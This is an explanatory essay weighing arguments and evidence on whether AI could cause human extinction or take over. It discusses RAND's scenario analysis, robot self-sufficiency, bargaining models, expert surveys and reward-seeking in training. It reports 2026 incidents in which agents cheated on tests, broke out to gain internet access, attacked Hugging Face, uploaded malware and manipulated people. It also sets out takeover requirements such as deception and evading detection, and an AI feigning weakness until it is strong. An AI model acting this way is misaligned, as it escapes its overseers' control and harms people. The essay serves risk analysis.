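| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The population would have to shrink tenfold six times to fall to 8,000. A catastrophe that killed 99.9 per cent of people would account for only three of those six reductions. The other three would probably be harder, because the survivors would include the most remote and best-prepared communities.

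### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 RAND, best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer wrote with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of society as extinction.

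They studied the threats of nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, they expected some people to survive and perhaps rebuild.

The RAND team could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to deal with them after society had broken down.

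Deliberate heating of the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team called this "a true extinction threat", but did not think ordinary climate change would wipe people out, even if an AI made it worse. The team also found it unclear what AI would contribute, so this is mainly a finding about what an extremely determined attacker of any kind might do.

In all three cases, the team thought extinction implausible unless somebody was deliberately trying to bring it about. An AI would need four things:

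- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep working without humans to maintain it

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked even one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to. Axios pointed out in September 2026 that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, which would take less capability than causing extinction. That judgement predates the summer's break-ins, though those came nowhere near causing a loss of control.

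RAND's results are less comforting than Vermeer's summary that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". The team tried to show that no extinction scenario holds up, but succeeded for only one of three threats. The team also warns that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. If the survivors had a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year, their chance of dying out within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent. They would have time to reduce the risk, but a catastrophe could still lead to extinction long after it happened.

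### Objections to RAND's method

The team studied each threat separately but conceded that a capable adversary might combine several. If two catastrophes each killed 99.9 per cent of people and were independent, together they would leave about 8,000 survivors, instead of the 8 million left by just one. The real number would probably be well above 8,000, because living somewhere remote helps people survive most disasters, so the same people would tend to survive both. Even so, studying one threat at a time makes humanity look safer than it is.

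The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, raised a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It said that three present-day experts had tried to predict what something far cleverer than themselves would do, without explaining why it would limit itself to the three threats they chose. This is a strong objection to any claim that the list of threats is complete, but a weaker one to the finding on nuclear war. That finding depends on how many warheads exist and how widely people are spread, which would be the same for a more intelligent attacker.

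RAND's method also leaves out extinction as a side effect. People have wiped out many species unintentionally, by taking over their habitat. An industrial economy run by AI might similarly expand until it left people too little land, energy or clean air. The AI would not need the aim of causing extinction, which is the first item on RAND's list. But it would need an enormous industry of its own, so this threat would arise much later than the others.

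One reader told the Observatory that it should have answered RAND with a counterexample, a strategy that would work. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), explains why such exchanges rarely settle anything. A worried person describes a catastrophe, and a sceptic points to an implausible step. The worried person then fixes or replaces that step, and the sceptic finds another weak point. The sceptic ends up thinking that the scenario never held together, while the worried person thinks that every objection had an answer.

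Nielsen, who is worried himself, thinks the best sceptical reply is that people will meet smaller versions of the problem first and deal with them, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. This reply does not dispute any particular step. He answers that it works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. He also faults both sides of the debate, saying that many sceptics look for minor holes without studying the best arguments and that much writing about extinction treats a believable story as fact.

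He traces the disagreement to how much people trust simple models. In the early 20th century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the planet, because each believed a different simplified model. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Progress on modeling AI catastrophes may be slower still, because anyone who could fill in a scenario's missing details has good reason not to publish them. The vagueness of public scenarios is therefore poor evidence that nothing could work, though it doesn't suggest that something could.

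### The sceptics' case from physical dependence

Two years before RAND's report, four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, argued that physical limits made extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Noema, 2023). They wrote that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and they thought AI "as it stands" was doing none of these. They also did not think greater intelligence decides the outcome. The spread of plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period, even though many of the animals that died out were presumably more intelligent than plants.

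Their central argument was that AI depends on people for electricity, chips, raw materials and repairs. A superintelligence would understand this and want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if the whole economy, from mines to data centres, ran by itself. They expected that to take a long time, with each major step a "checkpoint" where people could intervene.

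Some of the essay's claims about AI are out of date, such as its description of models as easily fooled and sometimes unable to do basic causal reasoning. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and the US government had briefly restricted exports of one Claude model because it was so good at hacking. These advances do not weaken the essay's reasoning, because Richards and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that AI would overcome its weaknesses.

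The essay's claim that robotics lags far behind software has held up much better. The checkpoints are more doubtful, because they help only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. In the summer, OpenAI's staff saw several warnings without understanding how serious they were. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to continue past each checkpoint.

AI's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations that suffer repeated breakdowns. If only people can restore the machines, an AI population that harms people also loses its ability to recover, which limits the harm. That limit disappears if the machines can restore themselves. The feedback also takes time, so it would presumably protect people less against a sudden attack than against slow harm.

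*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the same relationship as a bargain. An AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops needing them. After that, people's safety would depend on how much the AI would lose by fighting them, on laws that another AI enforced, or on the AI caring about them. Both results show that mutual dependence in 2023 or 2026 doesn't guarantee a lasting partnership, but they follow from the assumptions of mathematical models, so they don't show how soon any of this might happen.

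### Running the machines without people

Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed in January 2026 that forecasters watch for a "self-sufficient" AI population. By this she means AI systems, together with their robots, factories and power stations, that could make copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, they would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine raw materials, make new chips and build new power stations. She writes that today's AI clearly cannot do this.

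Computer chips can last for years, but a power grid needs attention every day. An AI that killed everyone before it could run the grid would therefore have very little time to learn how.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI might reach this point. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

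Lee's main reason is that physical technology usually takes longer than people expect. Six years earlier he visited a company whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still rare in most places. Humanoid robots also have much clumsier hands than people and need far more repair than a human body, which can work for decades. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, so better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

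Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating chip production is so profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is convincing if companies do automate these jobs first. An AI that had to begin its trial and error after people were gone would face the same difficulty as the people in Lee's scenario, and its power supply would also be failing.

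Cotra also mentions that a superintelligence could skip ordinary robots and develop microscopic machines that copy themselves. This could be much quicker, but it depends on the kind of leap in nanotechnology that Ball rejects. Lee thinks such technology might take decades to develop.

### How many robots, and how soon

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes the work of tens of millions of people. Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and people to do the rest, which is often the most awkward work. The last few people are the hardest to replace, as well as the hardest to kill. If the AI supply chain needs 50 million workers, automating 99 per cent of their work would still leave enough for 500,000 people, and automating 99.99 per cent would leave enough for 5,000.

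Robot production is growing from a small base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They consider this trend unreliable because most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity, and few could do much useful work. Output of robotic arms was about 570,000 but was doubling only every eight years.

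They then supposed that robots became able to do most manual work and that demand for them surged at the end of 2027. Factories would take months or years to build, and a shortage of precision gears would limit production. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

The usefulness of such an output depends on how long the robots last. At 10 million robots a year, the workforce would reach 50 million if each robot lasted five years. It would stay below 200,000 if each broke down for good after a week, as in Lee's example of a worn-out elbow motor. This is why Lee watches the cost of repairs as closely as the number of robots.

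Denain and Rivière left out robots that build other robots and AI that manages the expansion. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but that robots able to make more of themselves might at first double in about a year. Binder estimates a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy. Going from 10 million robots to a billion takes almost seven doublings, or about 40 years at the old rate and less than seven at the new one. These estimates cover how fast automated industry could grow once it no longer needed people, not how soon it would reach that point.

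An AI would not have to build all these machines itself, because people will make robots for ordinary work. RAND warned in a separate paper on robotics that millions of these robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Slow production gives people time to prepare, but control of the robots could change suddenly.

### Wait, coerce or keep people alive

Cotra argues that an AI would need to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, because otherwise it would destroy itself too. That risk would deter only an AI that valued its own survival and understood how much it needed people. RAND's fourth requirement matters even for an AI that was not deterred, since one that shut down partway through killing everyone would probably leave survivors.

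An AI might also make people work for it. Cotra describes workers who wear cameras on their heads and get instructions from an AI through earpieces, so they need no expertise of their own. Lee agrees that this could become possible at least a decade before robots could replace people completely, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, spread across every mine and telephone line, while Cotra thinks thousands might eventually be enough. Coercing or recruiting a few thousand people would be far easier than controlling tens of millions who could refuse to work.

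Even a self-sufficient AI might let people live. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would carry about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. If humanity avoided extinction, he expects that about 35 per cent of people would die on average. Together, these estimates give an expected death toll of roughly half of everyone alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

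Greenblatt thinks people could die in the struggle for control or as a by-product of industrial growth. He thinks it less likely that an AI would kill them because it actively wanted them dead. He estimates that once an AI had all the power, keeping humans alive would delay its expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Even a very weak preference for human survival might therefore be enough to save people from that expansion, unless rival AI systems were racing one another and could not accept the delay.

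A commenter accepted this logic but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Some of Greenblatt's reasons are also exotic, such as the possibility that alien civilisations would reward an AI for sparing humanity. Another commenter, discussing *But why would the AI kill us?*, put the chance that a takeover would kill billions closer to 50 per cent than to 99. Robot production figures and RAND's calculations cannot settle these disagreements, because they concern the motives of an AI that does not exist.

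### Why subjugation would be easier

RAND's four requirements look quite different if the AI wants to rule people and has no need to kill them all.

| Requirement | Eradication | Subjugation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Killing everyone, or expanding without regard for them | Control over the decisions that matter |
| Physical systems | Enough to reach every community | Enough to make resistance fail or seem pointless |
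| Persuasion and secrecy | Until people can no longer stop the AI | Secrecy until then, persuasion for as long as it rules |
| Running without human labour | Essential if the AI is to finish the job and survive | Unnecessary while people go on working |

The Existential Risk Observatory illustrates the difference with the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of its population of 9 million. Extinction would require killing more than 99.9999 per cent of people.

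The example makes subjugation look easier than it would be for an AI. Germany already had an army inside the Netherlands and could credibly threaten to bomb more cities. It then ruled through human soldiers and Dutch officials. Other countries kept fighting and freed the Netherlands five years later. To subjugate humanity permanently, an AI would have to leave no outside power capable of such a rescue. Even so, it could take control without reaching every remote community, because a few thousand people in the mountains could keep the species alive but could not overrule whoever ran the world's governments and factories.

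RAND's work therefore gives Ball some support on eradication and almost none on enslavement. Enslavement could also come first and eradication later. The Observatory points out that an AI in secure control could wait until it no longer needed people before deciding what to do with them. Until then, people would still have some power over it, because an AI that relied on millions of human technicians would be vulnerable to strikes and sabotage. That power would shrink as robots took over their jobs.

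## Would an AI try to take over?

Ball's March essay is mostly about an AI that wants to take over the world and fails. Other sceptics doubt that an AI would want to. The chance of a successful takeover is the chance that an AI tries, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the danger could be small if either doubt is justified. If each chance were 10 per cent, the chance of a successful takeover would be 1 per cent.

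The chance that an AI tries to take over depends partly on its chance of success, though. An AI that expected to fail would have a reason not to try, so Ball's obstacles would discourage attempts as well as defeat them. The same AI might try once the obstacles had shrunk. An argument about motives is therefore most valuable if it also holds for an AI that is confident of winning.

### Ball's argument from incentives

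In his December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball asked what an AI would do if it wanted to gain resources and power. He thought a violent uprising would be a poor choice, because wars use up money, lives and time and leave the two sides together with less than they had before. Businesses have been more successful conquerors in modern times. Ball also thinks that more intelligent beings tend to look for arrangements that benefit everyone, and that people are "not at our smartest" when they fight over a fixed or shrinking prize. So he would expect an AI that wanted power to create enormous economic value.

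Ball assumes here that the AI wants power and that nobody has really solved alignment. He disputes only the method it would use. He limits the argument to an AI of roughly human intelligence, because he finds it very hard to model the thinking of something smarter than himself.

Some experimental evidence links intelligence to cooperation. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups by intelligence and had them play the same games many times. The more intelligent groups learned to cooperate more, but the effect was strong mainly in games where cheating brought a quick gain and a later loss. The smarter players were probably better at foreseeing the loss. That reason to cooperate would not apply to an AI that could cheat once and never face retaliation.

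The example of business is also weaker than it looks. A modern company that seized a rival's factory by force would face the police and, if necessary, the army, so companies are peaceful partly because states are stronger. The East India Company faced less resistance in 18th-century India. It started as a trading company, and its commercial success helped pay for its conquests. It gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 after winning battles there, and by 1803 its army was about twice the size of Britain's.

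### What the stronger side will accept

Ball is right that fighting is wasteful, for a reason the political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If both sides know their chances of winning and can divide the prize, there is some division that both should prefer to fighting. But each side's share depends on who would win a war.

Suppose people and an AI are dividing 100 units of resources. The AI would win a fight for all of them with probability *p*, and it would lose *c* units by fighting, whether or not it won. On average, it would gain 100*p* − *c* units from a fight, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least that much. People can therefore keep up to 100(1 − *p*) + *c* units without a fight, capped at 100.

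| AI's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to the AI | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 units | 100 units |
| 50% | 10 units | 60 units |
| 95% | 10 units | 15 units |
| 95% | 1 unit | 6 units |

Nobody has to fight in any of these cases, but in the last one people keep almost nothing. A war would deprive the AI of any human work and trade it benefits from, so it has less to lose by fighting as machines replace people. A very strong AI could subjugate people through a series of bargains, each better for both sides than a war. Ball's argument is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that an AI would choose mass violence, but a poor reason to doubt that it would end up controlling people.

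Fearon also showed how two sensible sides can end up at war, for example when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose the winner of a fight gets 100 units, each side loses 10 units by fighting, and the AI has only a 10 per cent chance of winning today. People could expect to have 80 units after a fight. If the AI's chance will be 90 per cent in a few years, people who wait can expect to keep at most 20. They would do better to fight now unless the AI could promise not to exploit its later strength, and nobody could enforce that promise.

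An AI that understood this would have a reason to look weak or friendly until the balance of power had shifted in its favor. People could avoid the problem by keeping the power to enforce their agreements with AI systems, which requires more than both sides being intelligent.

### Pinker and Alexander on the drive to dominate

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, questions the motive that Ball takes for granted. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Natural selection made humans both intelligent and competitive, but in his view engineers can build intelligence without competitiveness. In 2022 he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", a phrase a reader quoted in the discussion *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*.

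Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs and do little to find the truth. But in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip-making AI that uses human bodies as raw material.

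Pinker's first argument was that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He accused his opponents of treating intelligence instead as a quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects this improvement to level off eventually but sees no reason for it to stop just below human ability. He also thinks Pinker has a poor forecasting record. GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep making such mistakes. GPT-4 could do the sum easily, and by October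 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander also cites evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either. If the skills needed for a takeover are correlated too, that is another reason to doubt that Ball's obstacles are independent.

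Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI would keep improving. But a more capable AI could still have no interest in power, and the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 does little to answer Pinker's point about observation and experiment.

Pinker's view of the drive to dominate is closer to his opponents' than it seems. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and he uses it to argue that a clever machine need not care about people. Pinker argues from much the same idea that such a machine need not want power. The reader who quoted Pinker's phrase suggested that Pinker had not come across instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI can have a reason to seek power even if it doesn't want power for its own sake.

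*AI 2027* has an ending in which the AI kills nearly everyone, and Pinker (2026) opened his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, by quoting it. In that passage the AI has no urge to rule and kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment" to its expansion. Someone can still find the story absurd, but the remark about alpha males doesn't show what is wrong with it.

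Pinker's point about evolution is stronger. Nobody breeds today's leading AI models to compete for survival, so there is less reason to expect them to want dominance as animals do. That could change. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour AI systems good at gaining resources and influence. If Ball is right that large numbers of ownerless agents will soon compete to earn their running costs, those that acquire and keep the most resources will tend to become more common, whether or not anyone designed them to.

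### Would engineers release an unsafe system?

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also doubted that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Engineers normally develop a technology in steps, test it before they use it, and keep improving its safety.

This is a fair description of how people make bridges and aircraft. It fits the summer of 2026 less well, because the trouble at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests. The engineers tested what their systems could do before releasing them, as Pinker would expect. But testing protects people only if failures during the tests are harmless, and these test environments failed to contain the agents.

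Grace makes a more careful version of Pinker's argument. She points out that AI systems would be at a disadvantage in the job market because people could not verify their intentions. Employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success in unforeseen ways. But she admits that owners will probably choose systems more single-minded than is good for society, because other people will bear part of the harm.

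An owner's decision to use a system depends on how much of the damage the owner bears. If a system earns its owner $10 million and causes $15 million of expected damage, but two thirds of the damage falls on strangers, the owner bears only $5 million and will still use it. Pinker's engineers could be entirely competent and still release such a system. Liability would help in this example by making the owner pay for all of the damage, but it could not do that if humanity went extinct.

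*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) satirically summarises the exchange in the novelist's voice. Pinker takes comfort from AI's need for chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. Ball disagrees with *AI 2027* on the same point, which is more about how people will behave than what the AI wants.

Robbins thinks Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. That is roughly true, but Alexander's opposition to a ban has limits. By Robbins's account, Alexander thinks the choice is between successful alignment research and a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Pinker said that "most" of the scenarios are preposterous, so he may not dismiss them all. Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive. Pinker quotes his estimates of the chance of extinction,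 which range from one in five to one in three.

### When a takeover is worth the trouble

Grace has a simpler reason than Pinker's to doubt that an AI would try to take over. She writes that taking over the world would help her find romance if it took no effort, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that she never considers it. The same is true of almost every human goal. A takeover would presumably be easier for an AI than for her, but it would have to be far easier to change from a ridiculous way of pursuing most goals to the obvious one.

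The most worrying goals are those that an AI can achieve only a small part of by lawful means. Suppose lawful means would get it a share *a* of the best possible result, a successful takeover would get it the whole result, and a failed takeover would get it nothing because people would shut it down. A takeover is then worth attempting only if its chance of success is greater than *a*. An AI that wants a warehouse to run smoothly might get 95 per cent of what it wants by doing its job, so it should not attempt a takeover unless it is more than 95 per cent sure of winning. An AI that wants as many paperclips as the planet's metal can supply might get only a millionth of them through lawful business, so even a very small chance of success would be enough.

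The calculation assumes that the AI cares only about its average result. It also shows why good behaviour by a weak system is limited evidence of how it would behave if it were stronger. If the warehouse AI's chance of winning rose from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, its best plan would change even if its goal stayed the same.

Grace also notes that people with bad values usually behave tolerably because they would not benefit from crime. A moderately misaligned AI could behave tolerably for a similar reason. She expects this to hold for a smaller range of values as AI becomes more capable, presumably because punishment is less of a threat to a more capable AI.

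Some people expect AI systems to revise themselves to pursue their goals more consistently. Grace thinks there is probably some pressure in this direction, but shows that such revisions can fail. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value oranges and pears equally. Its preferences are still circular. She suspects that most revisions would work better, but researchers would have to measure how fast an AI would become more consistent.

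Her most interesting objection is that most of the usual argument applies equally to corporations. They pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world. If corporations are less dangerous because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or consistent enough, then anyone making the argument about AI has to show that AI is different in those ways.

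Like Grace, Ball compares AI to businesses, so the same answer applies to both. The people inside a corporation can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and they have to live in the world it creates. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI would lack these protections. Grace's parallel is therefore reassuring about AI systems that work among people, but much less so about systems that replace them.

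Despite all these objections, Grace still thought the risk to human existence was a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think disaster "overwhelmingly likely". Her position has held up well, and it is close to what Ball said in September 2026, though he started out more sceptical.

### What training rewards

These arguments predate most of the evidence about AI systems' goals. Some of the best recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many approaches and a grader, usually another program, scores the results. The training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers hope this gives the model the goals they had in mind when they designed the scoring, but it could also teach the model to aim for a high score as a goal in itself.

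In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

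This supports the first step of the case for a sudden takeover, that training can produce goals nobody chose. But the evidence comes from one run of a fairly old model, and safety training might have changed the result. The goal it suggests is also rather narrow. A model whose goal is a good score on its current task has little reason to plan for the next decade, much like Grace's player in a timed chess game. It might become dangerous if training gave it the goal of scoring well over a long period, because controlling the grader would then guarantee good scores.

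*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during this kind of training. The framework predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

To see why this might happen, suppose a model makes a million attempts during training, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can help in 10,000 of them. If the developers use 10,000 kinds of task instead, the trick can help in only 100 attempts, but the habit of working out what the grader will reward can still help in all one million.

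The prediction matters because developers want varied training to make models more useful. But the habit of working out what a user needs would also help with many kinds of task, so varied training does not necessarily favour bad motives. Much depends on how often pleasing the grader takes different behaviour from doing the job properly. The framework is very new, and experiments will have to show how well its predictions hold.

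### Reckless agents

The incidents of summer 2026 are the closest thing to evidence from real attacks. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien say OpenAI's agents cooperated to cheat on tasks, gain resources and internet access, and investigate "their own mortality". METR's investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to pass their tests.

Both descriptions could be accurate. An agent trying to pass a test has a reason to look for passwords and internet access, and to find out why its runs end, because it cannot finish the test if its run stops. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. It shows that agents will seek some kinds of power when a task gives them a reason to, but not that they aim to gain power over people or would keep seeking power after passing the test.

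Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude in its September assessment. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models' instructions had told them that they were in a simulation, which partly excuses them. Anthropic's verdict calls for some caution because the company was judging its own product, though the verdict was not especially flattering. UK government testers reported a separate incident that was more troubling, because Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as an AI manipulating people.

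In the published accounts of the summer's incidents, the agents behaved more like a reckless courier than like someone seeking power. A courier who drives through red lights to deliver a parcel on time is dangerous, but that doesn't mean he wants to run the city. He stops speeding once he has delivered the parcel, whereas someone who wanted power would keep looking for opportunities to gain it.

Recklessness in an AI agent still matters. An agent that ignores limits to finish a task may treat human supervision as one more limit, and while it is working, it could be as hard to control as an agent that wanted to escape. The danger is also greater when the task is open-ended. An agent trying to pass a test may cause trouble for a few days, but one ordered to make a company as profitable as possible would never be finished, and could have good reasons to gather money and influence for years.

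The absence of ambition in these cases is also weaker evidence than it appears, because an AI that wanted power might hide it until it was likely to succeed. METR considered this kind of risk in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

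METR also saw examples that are not in the public version of its review, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's conclusion gives little support to Pinker's view that AI systems will lack dangerous motives, or to Ball's hope that they will prefer to trade. It gives some support to Ball's other argument, that an AI would fail if it tried to take over, but only for models as capable as those of July 2026. METR's measurements show that models are improving quickly.

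## How likely experts think it is, and why they differ

Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy or permanently cripple humanity range from less than 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The experts disagree about what AI could do and how people would respond, but some of the spread arises because they are estimating different events over different periods.

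### The newest surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. According to its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is slow, meaning that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. If progress is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work in 2030, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

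An overall figure also depends on how likely rapid progress is. If the two scenarios were equally likely and there were no others, the chance by 2100 would be roughly 6 per cent.

This survey is probably the best recent evidence of what a broad group of experts believes, but it concerns a catastrophe much smaller than extinction, which more than seven billion people could survive. It is also unclear whether forecasters counted catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon as "directly caused by AI". The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

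The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent, the median expert at 62 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent. Superforecasters are usually the sceptics about extinction, but their doubts evidently don't come from thinking AI is harmless.

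*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, rather than to estimate probabilities. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Of those surveyed, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

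The 3 per cent figure is easy to misread, because someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about fake news, which is already here. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, which the survey counted separately. The answers date from the summer of 2024. About 4 per cent of the 99,516 people invited gave usable answers, and nobody knows whether the others would have answered differently.

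*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers could favour this without expecting a catastrophe, because even a small chance of one could be reason enough to slow down.

### How wording changes the answer

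The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. They asked how likely future advances in AI were to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A minority with high estimates can pull the mean this far above the median. If 80 people say 5 per cent and 20 say 60 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 16 per cent.

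The question covers subjugation as well as eradication, but people often forget subjugation. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, cites a mean of 14.4 per cent as "extinction risk". That figure comes from a version of the question limited to the next 100 years.

In its previous survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and others how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause it. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Yet AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported a median of 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, a gap between 5 and 10 per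 cent in such surveys means very little.

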